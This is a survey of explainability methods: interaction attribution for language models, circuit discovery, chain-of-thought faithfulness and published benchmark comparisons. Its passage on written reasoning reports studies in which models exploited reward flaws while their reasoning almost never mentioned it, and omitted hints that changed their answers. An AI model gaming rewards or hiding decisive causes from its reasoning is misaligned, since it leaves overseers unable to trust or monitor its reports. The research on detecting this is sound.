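Here M is the set of masked features, T is a group of features, |T ∩ M| is the number of features in T that are masked, and F(T) is the strength of the joint effect of the features in T. In the example, the only non-zero term is F = 2 for "never" and "fails" together. SPEX relies on real language models similarly having a few large terms and a vast number close to zero.

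To find the large terms, SPEX assigns every group to one of 256 buckets and chooses 256 masks whose scores reveal the total in each bucket. Since large terms are rare, many buckets contain just one. SPEX then alters all the masks in a fixed way and queries the model again. A term changes sign if the alteration touches an odd number of its features, so the sign changes over many alterations spell out which features it involves. An error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy lines, keeps the number of alterations to about 5·log n for n features. SPEX uses three separate sets of buckets, so the number of queries is about

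3 · 256 · 5 · log n

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of queries needed to explain one answer at about 20,000 for 100 features. For 1,000 features, the number would rise by only half, to about 30,000. At the earlier price of a tenth of a cent per query, explaining an answer with 100 features would cost about $20.

Butler and colleagues' method needs about a tenth of the queries for the same fidelity. It masks random parts of the prompt, fits boosted trees to the resulting scores, and extracts the joint effects from the trees. Trees suit the task because large joint effects in language models tend to build on smaller ones. In the two tasks they examined, when one feature was dropped from an important group, the smaller group was also important more than 80 per cent of the time. Time fell less than queries did, by a factor of about three on a small text classifier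 and five on a larger image-and-text model. Trees did worse on artificial functions whose joint effects did not build on each other.

#### What the fidelity figures measure

The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both measure fidelity as R² on randomly masked prompts. SPEX scored up to 20 per cent higher than methods that do not model joint effects, and ProxySPEX scored about 15 to 25 per cent higher than a plain linear fit. SHAP's R² was below zero, so predicting the average score every time would have been more accurate.

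SHAP's poor result is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because Shapley values give most weight to very small and very large groups of words, which a test with random masks almost never draws. If a prompt has 256 words and each has an even chance of being masked, about 95 per cent of masks leave between 44 and 56 per cent of the words. The test also provides little information about the intact prompt, since people don't normally send a model half the words of a question. Butler and colleagues therefore added a test that starts from the full prompt and removes the features each method identifies as most influential. Removing the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those chosen by the linear fit. The language models in these experiments were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

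Because the trees are a surrogate, ProxySPEX reports their joint effects and not the language model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) computes the trees' joint effects exactly and then adds an estimate of the trees' error. With n features and groups of up to k, the variance of that correction can grow as n^(k−1) divided by the number of queries. Thies and colleagues recommend the method for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is far above n^(k−1), which is a million for groups of three among 1,000 words. The method had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets. Beyond 25 features, however, the correct values used in the comparison came from tree models, graph networks and synthetic functions, so the results don't establish the method's accuracy on long prompts.

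None of these methods handles thousands of separate tokens. Kang and colleagues apply SPEX to up to about 1,000 features and mask whole sentences in longer texts. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest group of three sentences that SPEX found matched the three that people had marked as necessary. This agreement is evidence of plausibility, but the explanation does not show which words in those sentences mattered.

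#### Query access and access to the weights

SPEX also works on closed models. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. Asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which fits the researchers' suspicion that the model was overfitted to the original puzzle. The analysis required the model's score for the answer "true", which a user who sees only text would have to estimate by sampling several answers for every mask.

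A laboratory that has the model's weights can replace most of these queries with derivatives. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives and reports 1,230 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 2,048 tokens, or about 1.2 seconds each. Splitting the prompts into overlapping windows cut the total to 690 seconds but lowered fidelity, measured as AOPC, from 0.58 to 0.54. Computing time is therefore a modest problem for such a laboratory, and it is harder to know how far to trust the scores.

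### Features and circuits inside the model

After each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which seldom have a clear meaning one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite such a list z as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢ·dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a direction, b is a constant, and aᵢ is the strength of direction i. For any one token, most aᵢ are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and usually name it after the texts in which aᵢ is highest. The name describes when the feature is active, but not how it affects the output.

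A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them that together carry out a task. A standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A researcher can find the circuit with activation patching. She runs the model on this sentence and on a second one in which Mary gives the apple, so the answer is "John". She then copies one component's activation from the second run into the first and records how much the model's preference for "Mary" falls.

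Exact patching takes a forward pass for every component or connection. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from a gradient:

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

where m is the log-odds of "Mary" over "John", and a and a′ are a component's values in the two runs. The estimate fails where the gradient is a poor guide to a large change, as it was for the lender's sharp threshold. Averaging the gradient over several steps, as integrated gradients does, reduces the error.

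#### How researchers score a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study model internals, define the fidelity of a circuit C in a model N as

f(C) = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ]

where m(C) is the preference for the right answer when everything outside the circuit takes its value from the second prompt, and m(∅) is the preference when every component does. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 3, the fully patched model prefers "John" by 3, and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 2.4, then f is 5.4/6, or 0.9.

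A large enough circuit always scores well, so Mueller and colleagues test circuits of many sizes. Their circuit-model distance is the average gap between f and 1 over all sizes, and zero is best. The table gives this distance for four methods of finding circuits and for random circuits. The second column gives a rough count of forward and backward passes per prompt for a hypothetical model with 12 layers and 30,000 connections, using five gradient steps.

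| Method | Passes | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | none | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | 30,000 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 3 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| With integrated gradients over inner values | 120 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

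Exact patching takes about 10,000 times as much computation as its gradient approximation, and on Qwen-2.5 it found much worse circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the computation required limited them to fewer prompts. Exact patching also removes each connection separately, so, like occlusion, it misses joint effects. Butler and colleagues avoided this by removing random groups from a set of 96 attention heads and fitting their trees to the results. The heads chosen this way preserved more accuracy than those chosen by a linear fit, but the 5,000 trials took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

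Mueller and colleagues also report a performance ratio, the average of f itself, for people who want to find the components that help the model do a task. On the names task, one method reached 3.20 with Gemma-2, meaning its circuits favored the right name far more strongly than the full model did. Such circuits may be useful for improving a model, but as explanations they leave out whatever made the full model perform worse.

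#### How the score depends on removal

The way a researcher removes components can change both the circuit and its score. When researchers used attribution patching to find circuits in GPT-2, the distance was 0.03 with replacement values from the second prompt, 0.29 with average values, and 0.30 with values trained to do as little harm as possible. They scored all three circuits with values from the second prompt, which favours the circuit found with those values.

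*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that the task a circuit is tested on depends on how the other components are removed. Setting components to zero destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Setting them to their average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

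A circuit's fidelity score can vary widely with the removal method, so it is hard to use unless the method is reported with it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) found a circuit for the names task in Llama-3.2-1B that scored a perfect 1.00 under patching. The same circuit scored only 0.35 when run alone, although it contained 371 of the model's 528 components. Another circuit, made of individual neurons, scored 0.89 under patching and −0.35 alone, meaning that it ranked the wrong name above the right one. Finding these circuits took no more than two and a half minutes.

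Later results on the benchmark have not solved this problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports some new best scores from combining several methods or dropping connections whose effect changes sign between samples of prompts. For GPT-2 on the names task, the distance fell only from 0.03 to 0.02. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, one of the strongest entries scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and did not compare running times.

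#### Circuits that change

Circuits are also unstable from run to run when the method draws a new sample of prompts each time. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) confirms this for attribution patching with integrated gradients and proposes CEAP, a method that is at least as stable at similar fidelity. Some of the variation reflects real differences within the model, because sentences with different templates activate different circuits. A researcher who mixes templates may therefore be averaging over several mechanisms.

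The researcher's settings can matter even more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed how one method combined results across prompts and how it replaced values. The new circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the usual one, meaning that the two shared only about 9% of their combined connections. Both could still score well if the model has several routes to the same answer, just as the lender's duplicate columns allowed two correct explanations. But an engineer who wants to edit the circuit for a task would not know which one to choose.

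#### Whether features do what their names suggest

Mueller and colleagues test features by swapping them between prompts. Suppose a feature is thought to hold the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If the researcher replaces its value with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. No method did well on this task, and the models may not have a separate variable for the carry.

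The methods did better on questions about cities. When the question was which continent a city is in, swapping selected sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 produced the expected answer 64 per cent of the time on average, slightly less than the 66 per cent for selected raw numbers from the same lists. Directions trained for the purpose reached 75 per cent. Sparse autoencoders are at a disadvantage against trained directions because they learn their features without being told which concept the researcher is studying, but the raw numbers had no such training either.

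More flexible methods score even higher. In Llama-3.1, adding a non-linear step raised accuracy for continents from 75 to 83 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may be able to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, so the extra accuracy may come from the explanation method rather than the model.

#### SHAP on sparse autoencoder features

Researchers also use attribution methods to decide which of thousands of features matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested one such method, SHAP, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used film-review sentences, GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two simple classifiers to predict from the features whether a review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. Then they increased each of 116 common features inside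 GPT-2 and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

| | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

These are rank correlations with the measured effects. SHAP had some success at finding the features with large effects. Both of its correlations for size remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but neither of its correlations for direction did. On the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed much better with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the interventions. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right about the model.

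Two features of the design make the result for direction less surprising. First, SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions changed GPT-2, and a correct explanation of one need not hold for the other. Second, and more importantly, the SHAP values were averaged. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average strength in the 2,000 test sentences and in the 100 reference sentences. Both sets were random samples from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is mostly chance. The classifier's weights, which involve no averaging, did predict direction. SHAP values for single sentences also did better than the averages, though their correlation with direction was still only about 0.1.

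In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time after additions but 52 per cent after deletions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

### The model's own reasoning

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Using it as an explanation requires no extra computation if the model writes it anyway, and the suppliers of many closed models show it to users in full or in summary. It is also easy to read, which makes it plausible whether or not it is faithful.

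In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used hints to test the fidelity of models' written reasoning. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and R1's in 39 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on several sets of tasks, each with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but for most of the sets its reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

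The hint works like a shortcut planted in training images, because the tester knows one thing that affected the answer. The results are strong evidence that written reasoning can omit a decisive cause, but they don't show that the stated steps are false. They may also exaggerate the problem for harder tasks, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but may need to write out a long calculation to complete it.

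Other tests alter the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes earlier work in which researchers cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, the model didn't need that half. *Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though the comparison covered only one type of hint and one set of questions.

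Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between answers. A model might answer yes when asked whether one film is older than another, answer yes again when the films are swapped, and give a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

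Researchers also distinguish fidelity from monitorability, which is whether someone reading a model's reasoning can identify the factors that matter. *Lie to Me* cites earlier work that introduced this distinction and found that monitorability varies sharply between model families. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between a model's thinking and its final answer, which matter to users who see only the answer.

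An outside user can run a small version of the hint test. If a lender's language model recommends refusing an applicant, the lender can change her postcode and ask again, running each version several times because the answers vary. If the recommendation depends on the postcode and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete. A laboratory can also patch internal values to see which of the written steps correspond to something in the calculation, but it then faces the difficulties of scoring circuits.

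The table sets the three approaches against the four requirements. All the stability entries concern run-to-run stability.

| | Scores for parts of the prompt | Features and circuits | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | good at predicting scores on randomly masked prompts; less evidence for intact ones | high for circuits on simple tasks, but depends on how components are removed | often omits a hint that changed the answer |
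| Stability | varies with the random masks; more queries help | circuits vary with the sample of prompts | varies each time the model writes an answer |
| Cost | roughly 2,000 to 20,000 queries for 100 parts | a few passes per prompt with gradients, tens of thousands without; sparse autoencoders also need training | nothing beyond the answer itself |
| Applicability | models that return probabilities | models whose weights are available | models that show their reasoning |
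| Bottleneck for an outside user | cost | applicability | fidelity |
| Bottleneck for a laboratory with the weights | fidelity | fidelity and stability | fidelity |

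## What published comparisons have found

A developer choosing an explanation method may look for a published comparison instead of running every test herself. The main comparisons cover attribution methods for tabular, image and 3D data, but not circuits or written reasoning.

The choice of method matters because the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024). Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Krishna and colleagues also surveyed data scientists, who had no principled way to resolve such conflicts and often relied on ad hoc rules.

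Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. On the loan model, the Shapley values and the occlusion values are both exact, but their rank correlation is −0.78.

### The first benchmarks

Researchers built benchmarks to replace ad hoc rules with measurements. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) presents software that tests six attribution methods and a random control on tabular data. The software measures fidelity, input stability and fairness (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people). Seven of its eight data sets are real, and three of those concern credit.

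In tests with known answers, an accurate model may not use the features that determined the labels. The eighth data set, which is artificial, addresses this problem. Agarwal and colleagues generate independent features and sort the records into well-separated clusters, each with its own relevant features. They prove that any accurate model trained on these data must follow the known pattern. Real tables rarely have independent features, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

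M4, a benchmark by Li, Du and colleagues (2023), compares the fidelity of attribution methods across several kinds of data and model. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, criticise M4 for leaving out stability and OpenXAI for relying on synthetic data. The omission in M4 is a real gap, but OpenXAI also includes seven real data sets.

### LATEC's ranking of 17 methods

Klein and colleagues built LATEC because earlier comparisons used few methods and metrics and gave opposite results for some methods, such as Grad-CAM. LATEC has 17 methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure fidelity, six measure input stability and three measure how simple a heatmap is. It uses nine data sets, three each of images, volumes (3D scans) and point clouds, with two convolutional networks and one transformer for each data set. Not every method runs on every model, which leaves 7,560 combinations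 of method, metric, model and data set. Each combination is scored on 50 inputs.

The metrics use different units, so averaging their scores would make little sense. For each metric, Klein and colleagues take a method's median score on each pair of data set and network, average the nine medians for that type of data, and rank the methods. They then report the mean and standard deviation of each method's ranks across the metrics. The standard deviation is large when a method's rank varies widely from one metric to another.

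The table gives average ranks for six methods, with fidelity first and input stability second. Lower ranks are better. The middle rank is 9 for images and volumes and 7.5 for point clouds, where only 14 methods ran.

| Method | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 5.7, 4.2 | 7.0, 5.3 | 8.0, 7.5 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8, 7.7 | 9.4, 9.8 | 8.2, 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.7, 8.3 | 8.6, 6.8 | 7.5, 7.3 |
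| Plain gradient | 10.7, 5.5 | 10.2, 5.7 | 7.9, 6.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3, 14.5 | 8.8, 14.5 | 7.0, 9.0 |
| LIME | 14.7, 14.5 | 8.8, 12.3 | 5.2, 13.2 |

Expected Gradients resembles integrated gradients but averages over many reference inputs instead of one. Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice, partly because the user does not have to pick a single reference. None of the 18 earlier comparisons they reviewed had included it. Expected Gradients did well on images and volumes but was only average on point clouds. No method did well on everything.

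DeepLIFT compares the value of each unit in a network with its value for a reference input, and DeepLIFT SHAP averages the results over many references. DeepLIFT SHAP ranks slightly higher than Expected Gradients for fidelity on images, but it is less stable. Both methods estimate Shapley values, as does KernelSHAP, which ranks near the bottom on images. A developer therefore cannot assume that one SHAP method will perform like another.

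The poor results for LIME and KernelSHAP on images depend heavily on the number of altered copies of the input used for each explanation. Klein and colleagues gave each method only ten, far too few to estimate a coefficient for each of the roughly 200 patches in an image. People who use LIME on tables commonly draw 1,000 copies or more. The results are a good reason not to run LIME with ten copies, but they are little evidence of how it performs with enough.

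LIME's first place for fidelity on point clouds is harder to explain, because it had to assign scores to about a thousand points from the same ten copies. It also ranked worst for stability. Either the smoothness of the fitted model helped it on these data, or the fidelity metrics give high scores for something other than accuracy.

For volumes, three of the 11 fidelity metrics produce the same ranking of all 17 methods, and that ranking mostly follows the order of the methods in the published table. This could happen if the scores were too close to separate the methods. Without those three metrics, Expected Gradients would rise from fourth to second on volumes.

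LATEC also doesn't include a random explanation as a control. Its rankings show which methods did better than others, but even the top method could be unfaithful.

### How far LATEC's metrics agree

Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. On images, the metrics usually agreed about KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. For occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and DeepLIFT, the metrics agreed significantly more than chance in only about 27 per cent of cases.

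Even this figure may be too high, because it includes the three simplicity metrics, which almost always agree with each other. If they agreed every time, the figure for the 17 fidelity and stability metrics would be about 14 per cent. The test has a 10 per cent false-positive rate, so random ranks would pass it about that often.

Some of the disagreement comes from metrics that work like the method they are used to evaluate. Occlusion, which blanks out regions of an image, ranks third on a metric that also replaces regions. It ranks sixteenth on pixel flipping, which in LATEC replaces smaller groups of pixels. A developer of a region-based method could therefore make the method look good by choosing a region-based metric.

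On images, a method that combines relevance propagation with attention ranks first of 17 on three fidelity metrics, including ROAD, and last on a fourth, which LATEC calls sufficiency. Sufficiency checks whether inputs with similar heatmaps receive the same label. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this hardly works on ImageNet, because a sample of 50 images from 1,000 classes contains few with the same label. Sufficiency still counts as much as any other metric in the average.

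The stability metrics also give conflicting rankings. Integrated gradients ranks first on images by both the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but eleventh or twelfth by the three relative stability metrics. Expected Gradients ranks first on all three relative metrics but ninth and seventh on the other two. Because the relative metrics are so similar, counting them separately gives one idea half the weight across the six metrics. If each family of metrics counted once, Expected Gradients would still lead on images, but with an average rank of 5.0 against 5.7 for Grad-CAM.

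This helps explain a conflict with Møller and colleagues, who found Grad-SHAP, another name for Expected Gradients, to be among the least stable methods. Their sensitivity measure is closer to max-sensitivity than to the relative metrics. The conflict may also arise partly because Klein and colleagues kept only positive attributions, which removes any instability in the negative values, and rescaled every heatmap.

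### Comparisons on tables in 2026

Katakam tested methods on three artificial tables with known answers. Each method was scored on rank correlation, the share of the correct top features it found, and the share of its total attribution that went to irrelevant features, which should be zero.

Katakam's own gradient-based method came first on seven of the nine results. LIME found more of the correct top features on the linear table, 91.5 per cent against 89.5 per cent. SHAP led by 0.1 percentage points on a table whose labels depend on sines, squares and a product. LIME came last on all three scores for that table and for another built from products.

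The differences in irrelevant attribution are larger than those in rank. On the table built from products, Katakam's method gave 40 per cent of its attribution to irrelevant features, compared with 50 per cent for SHAP and 63 per cent for LIME. Explaining the test set took Katakam's method 0.02 seconds, LIME 14 seconds and SHAP 33 seconds. A developer who wants only the order of the main features might still choose SHAP on the second table, because it almost tied with Katakam's method there.

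On the two real tables, where the ROAR scores were almost tied, gradient times input came second on one and last on the other.

#### Network intrusion detection

Intrusion detection models classify records of network traffic as normal or as attacks. The features of each record have to obey rules. For example, the longest packet cannot be shorter than the average packet, and a flag that exists only in TCP must be zero under other protocols. Explanation methods that change features independently can query the model on impossible records.

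*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compares four ordinary feature attribution methods with versions that take network protocol rules into account. The new version of LIME samples realistic protocols and repairs each altered record before querying the model. The new versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT use a real record near the decision boundary as the reference input instead of zeros.

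The study reports fidelity, run-to-run stability and time, averaged over four data sets. Fidelity here is the correlation between the size of the attributions and the drop in the score when the tester replaces the top features with their means. Stability is the Jaccard index of the top features in repeated runs. Each cell gives the ordinary version first and the rule-aware version second.

| Model and method | Fidelity | Run-to-run stability | Milliseconds |
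|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.63, 0.62 | 1.00, 1.00 | 65, 829 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.28, −0.07 | 0.63, 0.46 | 92, 1,691 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.57, 0.43 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.7, 55 |
| Neural network, DeepLIFT | 0.51, 0.54 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.01, 6.7 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.79, 0.80 | 1.00, 1.00 | 14, 249 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.38, 0.49 | 0.69, 0.74 | 127, 1,738 |
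| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.58, 0.71 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.1, 1,991 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.23, 0.18 | 0.65, 0.54 | 123, 1,737 |

SHAP has the highest fidelity for every model, whether or not the rules are taken into account. Taking them into account makes every method at least 12 times slower and substantially improves fidelity only for SHAP on XGBoost and LIME on the random forest.

LIME's fidelity score changed sign in five of the 12 pairs of model and data set. For the neural network on one data set, it fell from 0.49 to −0.30. Only the way LIME generated its altered records had changed, since the test replaced features with their means throughout. But this replacement can also create impossible records, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. A negative score could therefore mean that the new explanation is poor, or that the test queries the model on records that the new explanation excludes by design.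 Distinguishing between the two would require a fidelity test that avoids impossible records.

The stability results are also less clear than the study's main claim suggests. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise six cases in which ordinary LIME had perfect stability and the rule-aware version averaged only 0.575. In the other six cases, the rule-aware version raised average stability from 0.31 to 0.58. The perfect scores all come from two of the data sets, across all three models. A fixed random seed would produce perfect scores automatically, and the study does not report its seeds.

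A further test compared explanations before and after an attacker altered the record. Changing the reference input raised the average similarity from −0.02 to 0.45 for DeepLIFT and from 0.21 to 0.41 for integrated gradients. Higher similarity is not clearly better here, because the attack is meant to change the prediction, and an explanation that stays the same when the prediction changes may not reflect the reason for the change. At medium strength, the attack made the network misclassify 51.5 per cent of the records it had originally classified correctly.

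The choice of reference also affects how closely methods agree. With the same borderline reference, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had rank correlations above 0.91 on three of the data sets, while the average across all 66 pairs of models and methods was 0.26 to 0.31. Close agreement between two methods that share a reference therefore does not confirm that either is right.

### Credit tools and medical heatmaps

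FinRegLab, a non-profit organisation, worked with two Stanford professors to test tools that explain credit models, as reported in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). They applied the tools to four credit-card models, from a logistic regression with more than 40 features to a neural network with several hundred. The full study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), covers commercial tools from seven companies as well as open-source tools. A shorter paper with the same title lists fidelity, consistency and usability as the criteria.

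Some of the tools reliably identified the features that mattered for a regulatory task, even in complex models, but none was best for all three tasks: giving reasons for refusals, checking for discrimination and managing the risk of relying on a faulty model. FinRegLab concludes that lenders should choose a tool to suit their model and task.

Lenders have traditionally tried to reduce disparities between groups by finding the features that contribute most to them and removing or adjusting those features. In FinRegLab's tests, this made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models gave better results, probably because they adjusted more features at once. So even when an explanation correctly identifies the features behind a disparity, removing them may not fix it.

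For medical devices, Lago and colleagues propose a two-part scorecard to accompany each explanation method. The descriptive part lists the method, the software, the intended users and task, the model, and known cases where the method fails. The second part reports four criteria: consistency (their word for input stability), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, which is the explanation's effect on how well people do the task.

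To illustrate consistency, Lago and colleagues varied the radiation dose and rotated computer-generated mammograms, then compared heatmaps from two methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. The heatmaps changed noticeably while the lesion detector's accuracy stayed stable. They treat this as inconsistency in the explanations. But accuracy is an average over many images, so it could stay stable even if the detector treated some of the altered images differently. One of their examples also rotates the image by 50 degrees, which is a large change.

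Clinically relevant changes are still better than arbitrary noise, because a hospital can expect to encounter them. The scorecard would be more useful to a hospital if it also required a report of computing time, which none of its four criteria measures.

### What recurs and what reverses

The comparisons differ in which requirements they measured, so a method can win one without having faced the test that another developer cares about.

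| Comparison | Fidelity | Stability | Cost | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues (OpenXAI) | yes | input | no | neural networks and logistic regression |
| M4 | yes | no | no | several types |
| Klein and colleagues (LATEC) | yes | input | no | nine image and 3D architectures |
| FinRegLab | yes | "consistency" | no | four credit models |
| Lago and colleagues | yes | input | no | one lesion detector |
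| Møller and colleagues | yes | input | yes | four image networks |
| Katakam | yes | no | yes | neural networks |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | yes | run-to-run, and input under attack | yes | neural network, random forest, XGBoost |

Retraining stability is the largest gap in the published comparisons. Klein and colleagues did not retrain their models with different seeds. Katakam used four seeds, but each seed also produced new data, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of retraining.

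The most consistent result, found for images, tables, credit models and network traffic, is that no method performs best everywhere. Comparisons also repeatedly find LIME unstable, both between runs and between similar inputs, although LATEC's ten copies exaggerate this instability. Gradient methods are much faster than LIME wherever researchers measured both.

Other results reverse from one setting to another, usually for an identifiable reason.

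| What reverses | One result | Opposite result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's fidelity on tables | close to first on linear data | last on non-linear data | type of data |
| Stability of integrated gradients on images | first of 17 by max-sensitivity | twelfth by relative output stability | metric |
| DeepLIFT's similarity under attack | −0.02 with a reference of zeros | 0.45 with a borderline record | reference input |
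| LIME's run-to-run stability on two traffic data sets | perfect with ordinary sampling | 0.575 with realistic records | sampling, possibly the seed |

SHAP's ranking also varies, but the name covers several algorithms. KernelSHAP with ten samples did badly in LATEC. Katakam used a SHAP algorithm for neural networks, with 200 reference records, and it came first or second on the two non-linear tables. These results are compatible because they come from different algorithms with very different amounts of data.

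A developer can therefore rely on a comparison only as far as its conditions match her own. If her model scores loan applicants, the intrusion detection study is probably a better guide than LATEC, because the intrusion study uses tables with dependent features and includes tree ensembles. She would still have to repeat the test on her own model, since traffic records and credit records follow different rules.

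### What a comparison has to report

Sarpong and Commey trace many conflicts between attributions to five choices that studies often leave unstated. Their checklist asks researchers to report them:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference, which is the input or set of inputs used for comparison;
- the path along which a method such as integrated gradients averages the gradient;
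- the perturbation distribution, which determines the altered inputs that LIME, occlusion or RISE use;
- the conservation rule, which determines how relevance propagation divides the score.

Not every method involves all five choices. LIME has no path, for example, and the plain gradient has no reference. A study that doesn't report one of the choices its methods do involve may be impossible to repeat, even if it publishes every score.

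The metrics in a comparison also require such choices. Readers need to know both sets of choices to judge whether low scores, such as LIME's negative ones in the intrusion detection study, are due to the explanation or the test.

Seth and Sankarapu warn that researchers can adjust a metric's settings until their preferred method does well. Klein and colleagues reduced this risk by finishing all adjustments to the metrics before computing any rankings. Their published settings also show that LIME had only ten altered copies, which affects how its rank should be interpreted.

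Results for each model and data set are more useful than an average alone. For example, LIME's average stability of 0.63 on the neural network in the intrusion detection study comes from values of 0.17, 0.37, 1.00 and 1.00.

Missing details also make published running times less useful. The intrusion detection study gives 0.01 milliseconds for DeepLIFT but omits the hardware and timing procedure. A bank could tell from that figure that DeepLIFT was faster than LIME in the same study, but could not estimate how many refusals its own computer could explain in an hour.
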